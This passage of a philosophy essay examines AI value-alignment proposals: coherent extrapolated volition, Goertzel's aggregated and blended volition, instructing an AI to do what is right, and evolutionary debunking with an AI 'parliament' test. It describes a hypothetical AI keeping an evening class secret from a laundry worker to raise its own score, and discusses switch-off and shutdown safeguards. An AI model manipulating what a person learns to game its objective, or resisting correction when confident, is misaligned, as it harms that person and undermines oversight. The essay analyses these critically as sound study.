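Suppose the machine must do what is best for Marta, the laundry worker who can barely read, and it has two functions for scoring her options. One is based on her contentment and gives 8 to staying at home and 5 to the evening class. The other is based on her learning and gives 4 to staying at home and 9 to the class. If the machine assigns each function an equal probability of being right, staying at home scores 6 and the class scores 7, so it should encourage her to go. But suppose it could stop her from ever hearing about the class. She would then show no sign of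 wanting to learn, and on that evidence the machine would assign a 95% probability to the contentment function. Staying at home would then score 7.8, which is higher than the 7 for encouraging her to go, so the machine would get a better score by keeping the class secret.

Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the machine adjusts its values to fit the facts it can most easily bring about. The fox made the same mistake about the grapes, but the machine makes it on Marta's behalf. Designers could try to remove the incentive, but like idealisation theorists, they would first need to decide which changes in Marta count as evidence about her good and which as interference with it.

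### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for an AI that works out what people would want on reflection is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his volition is for box B. Under CEV, an AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and estimate what they would decide if:

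- they knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
- they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better;
- they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. In fact he simply hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he became less hateful, as he hopes to, he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it;
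- they "had grown up farther together". The AI has to model how people influence one another, because nobody develops values alone in a padded cell.

The AI also considers people's own views about reflection. Before working out what an improved Fred would want, it asks which of his desires Fred would like it to take into account. Yudkowsky sees that this could become circular, because the AI can't ask which definition of wisdom a wiser Fred would choose until it knows what would make him wiser. It can instead ask which definition Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then let that improved Fred revise the definition, and so on.

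This gives the process a definite starting point, which Carlsmith's circular procedures lacked. But the programmers have to choose that starting point, and a mistake in it could survive every later round. If Fred had learned to distrust outsiders, a version of him who knew more and thought faster might find better reasons for his distrust.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far the AI can trust a result. One is *spread*, which is how unpredictable someone's volition is. Marta's is unpredictable because whether she would go to the evening class depends on what she learns first, so Yudkowsky would have the AI leave her options open until she decided. CEV therefore doesn't have to choose the correct order for Marta to learn things. But if most of what people care about depends on the order in which they learn things, CEV will have little to recommend.

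*Muddle* measures inconsistency. If Marta would resent the class being offered and would also resent it being cancelled, her volition about it is muddled.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If the distance is short, Marta would readily agree with the result, for instance once she saw that adults can learn to read. If it is medium, she would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. If it is long, she would find the result incomprehensible, as Carlsmith finds the tiny machines that his galaxy-sized self wants to build.

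Yudkowsky first used these measures to limit what the AI could do. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohered, and it would weigh how strong and settled those wishes were as well as how many people had them. A firm preference of 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled preference of 60%. The AI would also need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, suppose it is 80% likely that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake.

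That caution makes sense, because following a mistaken warning usually does less harm than following a mistaken command. But by the end of the essay, Yudkowsky had decided that these limits might belong only in the world CEV creates, not in the starting procedure. He worried that they would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. If he is right, people would have the least protection from strange conclusions while the AI is rewriting its own rules.

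### Whose volition, and what if people disagree

CEV starts with the volitions of everyone now alive and gives the programmers no extra say. Chimpanzees aren't included at first, but they could be added if humanity's extrapolated volition favored it. Yudkowsky considered giving each person a separate volition that no majority could overrule. He thinks this would be hard to undo, because individual volitions would have no way to turn themselves into a collective one, while a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals. He also thinks separate volitions could go badly for babies, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult.

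To explain why everyone should count, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He wouldn't want them to install their reading of the Qur'an, and they wouldn't want him to install his atheism. The best advice each side could give and hope the other would follow is to extrapolate everyone's wishes. Like Rawls's veil of ignorance, this thought experiment stops people from tailoring the advice to favor themselves. But the argument works only on people who think they might be wrong. A religious ruler without doubts would tell every programmer to build in the true faith and see no reason to trust the extrapolated wishes of unbelievers.

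Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because people often disagree about facts, reason badly or act on impulses they would rather not have. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, as those between Israelis and Palestinians may, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This is too optimistic, since hatreds also add up when a large majority directs them at the same small group. The fanatic who wants to drive a minority out of his country may have millions of allies, and the minority's opposition may not be enough to stop them.

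Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone create conscious beings on a computer and torture them. He still refuses to build a list of rights into the starting procedure, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on the world. He also says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone who could look at the result and switch the AI off but couldn't change the result.

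This is a real safeguard, but it brings back the kind of judgement CEV was meant to avoid. If the judge shuts down a world where 80% of people torture simulated minds, she is deciding that what people would want on reflection isn't good enough. She can't base that decision on the extrapolated wishes she has rejected.

People's wishes may also fail to cohere at all. Yudkowsky says the AI should then report that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and shut down safely. The programmers could try another reasonable procedure, but only a few times. He thinks at least three attempts would be fair, but anyone who made sixteen would probably be looking for the answer they liked. Different reasonable procedures might also lead to different stable results. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't mind which one people got, as long as it was a nice place to live, but he doesn't say who would judge that.

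Yudkowsky denies that CEV has any moral authority and says he would have no duty to change his opinions if he disagreed with it. This makes his position more honest than Bosanquet's, because he doesn't tell people who lose out that the result is what they really will. But an AI far more powerful than any government would act on the result.

Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, a friend shouldn't act on Fred's volition beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a powerful AI, because granting Fred a wish that would kill him wouldn't help him. That is a good reason for the AI to refuse Fred's request, but not to do something else that he rejects. Hobhouse's objection to Bosanquet would also apply to an AI that did so.

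The best defence of CEV is that whoever builds the first superintelligence will affect everybody, whatever goal they give it. Basing that goal on what humanity would want would therefore be less of an imposition than installing the programmers' own principles. This is a strong reply to a programmer who would install their own principles, but not to someone who thinks nobody should build such a machine without people's actual consent.

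### Goertzel's version

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered an alternative that stays much closer to what people want now. LessWrong's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* explains that the AI starts with the goals and beliefs that different people actually have. It then looks for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the sets people already have, and support from evidence. The AI doesn't try to predict what wiser versions of those people would think.

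Goertzel objects that CEV takes away something essential to being human, because the machine resolves people's inconsistencies for them. According to the AI Alignment Forum, he would rather respect the way people work out their own conflicts, even if more of their bad qualities survive. If a machine had told the pianist how her reflections would end, she would have missed the evenings she spent thinking about her father and the quartet, and might not have recognised the conclusion as hers.

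However, Goertzel's version also departs from people's actual wills. The requirement for evidence would remove Marta's belief that adults can't learn to read well, and the requirement for consistency would settle some conflicts she hasn't settled herself. But because the AI begins with present wishes, it would still count her lack of interest in books and the wishes of villagers who don't think girls need school, so some of the worst effects of deprivation and prejudice might remain almost unchanged.

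Designers would also have to choose how to measure compactness and how to combine different people's goals. Goertzel regards this freedom as an advantage, but two reasonable choices could favour different people.

He later changed the name to "coherent blended volition", because readers had taken him to mean that the AI should average people's values. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he meant a creative combination of different perspectives. For example, averaging the pianist's two ends might have meant touring for half the year and visiting her father for the other half. She found something better by moving the quartet's rehearsals to his flat. A good blend can satisfy people more fully than a compromise, but finding one takes judgement about what each person values, which the four measures don't supply.

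### Telling an AI to do what is right

Designers could tell an AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to find out what that is, instead of relying on anyone's wishes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call such instructions indirect normative targets. Their examples include whatever values the true moral theory endorses and whatever values the evidence best supports. This approach is attractive because programmers don't have to solve ethics first. If torture is wrong, the AI would refuse to help torture simulated minds even if 80% of humanity wanted to do it.

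But there may be no moral facts for the AI to find, in which case the instruction refers to nothing. A cautious machine might then do nothing. A machine trained always to produce an answer might adopt whichever theory its training had made most familiar. The designers could tell it to fall back on CEV if there were no moral facts, but it would first have to decide that there were none, and philosophers have argued about that for centuries.

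The moral facts might also be unwelcome. If the right thing to do is to maximise happiness, the AI might replace human beings with creatures that get more happiness from the same resources. People who had given the instruction because they believed in moral facts couldn't complain that the AI had misunderstood them. But they might reasonably decide not to build it, just as a person can refuse to follow her idealised self.

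A weaker instruction would let the AI follow people's wishes as long as its actions were morally permissible. Most people's view of morality would leave the AI a lot of room, because it permits many different lives and societies. But if morality always requires the best possible outcome, only the best action is permissible, and the weaker instruction becomes the same as the stronger one. If there are no moral facts, nothing is morally forbidden, so the limit would disappear and the AI could help Caligula.

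Wright and Sparks want designers to build machines that can judge for themselves which ends are good. They criticise the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI should try to satisfy people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. The uncertainty is meant to make the AI keep asking for guidance and let people switch it off. Wright and Sparks agree that uncertainty matters, but they think Russell adds it only to keep the AI under control. A machine trying to respond to good reasons would have its own grounds for being unsure.

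Even if that is so, the two machines would behave differently once they became confident. Russell's would act on its estimate of what people wanted, and the other on its estimate of what was good. Victor might prefer the second machine if it was right about poker, but no one could easily check whether it was. Being able to switch it off would therefore matter most when it was most confident that he shouldn't.

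Yudkowsky thinks CEV already allows for moral truth. If some moral argument would convince any human who heard it with an open mind, extrapolated people would accept it and the AI would act on it. CEV would miss only truths that people can't reach by reflection, such as those McDowell thinks a badly brought-up person might see only after a conversion. An AI told to do what is right could in principle act on such truths. But people would have to trust the AI about a moral claim they would reject even after knowing more and thinking longer, and they couldn't tell whether the claim was true or a mistake.

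### Whether evolution has distorted people's values

All these plans use human values at least as a starting point. Dale and Saad ask what follows if evolution shaped those values without regard to whether they were correct. They adapt an example in which someone discovers that she believes baobab trees are native to Australia only because she took a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but she no longer has any justification for it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why those values should match the moral truth.

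A sweeping version of the argument would discredit all moral beliefs, including any belief about which target an AI should have. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because the belief that this is the right instruction would be equally suspect. Most versions are narrower, and philosophers have used them against selfishness, the wish for retribution and favouring human beings over other animals. Dale and Saad point out that even a weak argument of this kind could reasonably lower someone's confidence in a moral view, though they don't claim that any of these arguments succeeds.

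Sharon Street used an evolutionary argument to support the view that moral facts depend on what people value. If she is right, there are no independent moral truths for evolution to have led people away from. But learning how a particular value evolved could still give people reason to doubt it. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, and would lose the belief after learning how it evolved. If moral facts depend on what people would accept on reflection, the evidence about evolution counts against the belief. Evolutionary arguments would also affect CEV, because people who knew more would know where their values came from. Some might stop favouring their own group. Others might decide that the accidental origin of this loyalty is no reason to give it up, just as people stay attached to their home towns despite being born there by chance. People could end up disagreeing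 more than they did before.

An AI might encounter these arguments too, even if its makers tried to hide them. Suppose designers train it to accept the argument against favouring human beings, which traces that attitude to tribal loyalty. It might then reject all other attitudes with a similar origin, including people's special concern for friends and family. It could also apply the argument to its own values, since it would know that human beings had shaped them for their own purposes. Dale and Saad conclude that an AI responding to such arguments should err towards changing its values too little. If it changes too slowly, people may be able to correct it later, but one drastic mistake could be permanent.

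To make an AI cautious in this way, they propose a parliament of several AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when a large majority or all of them agree. In one of their examples, designers train three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to reason as a utilitarian, as someone who believes in strict moral duties, and as a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers give all three invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral fact. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The models aren't told that this person doesn't exist. The parliament passes the test if at least one of them votes no.

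A parliament like this would sometimes be too slow. Dale and Saad admit that it wouldn't suit motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing. Their example also makes the members look more independent than they would be. Three copies of one model learned from the same text and probably share many errors. If a clever argument fools one, it may well fool the others, whatever moral theory each has learned to defend. Dale and Saad also suggest using systems with different designs and training data, which would make a unanimous vote better evidence. But nearly all the available data comes from humans, who share an evolutionary history.
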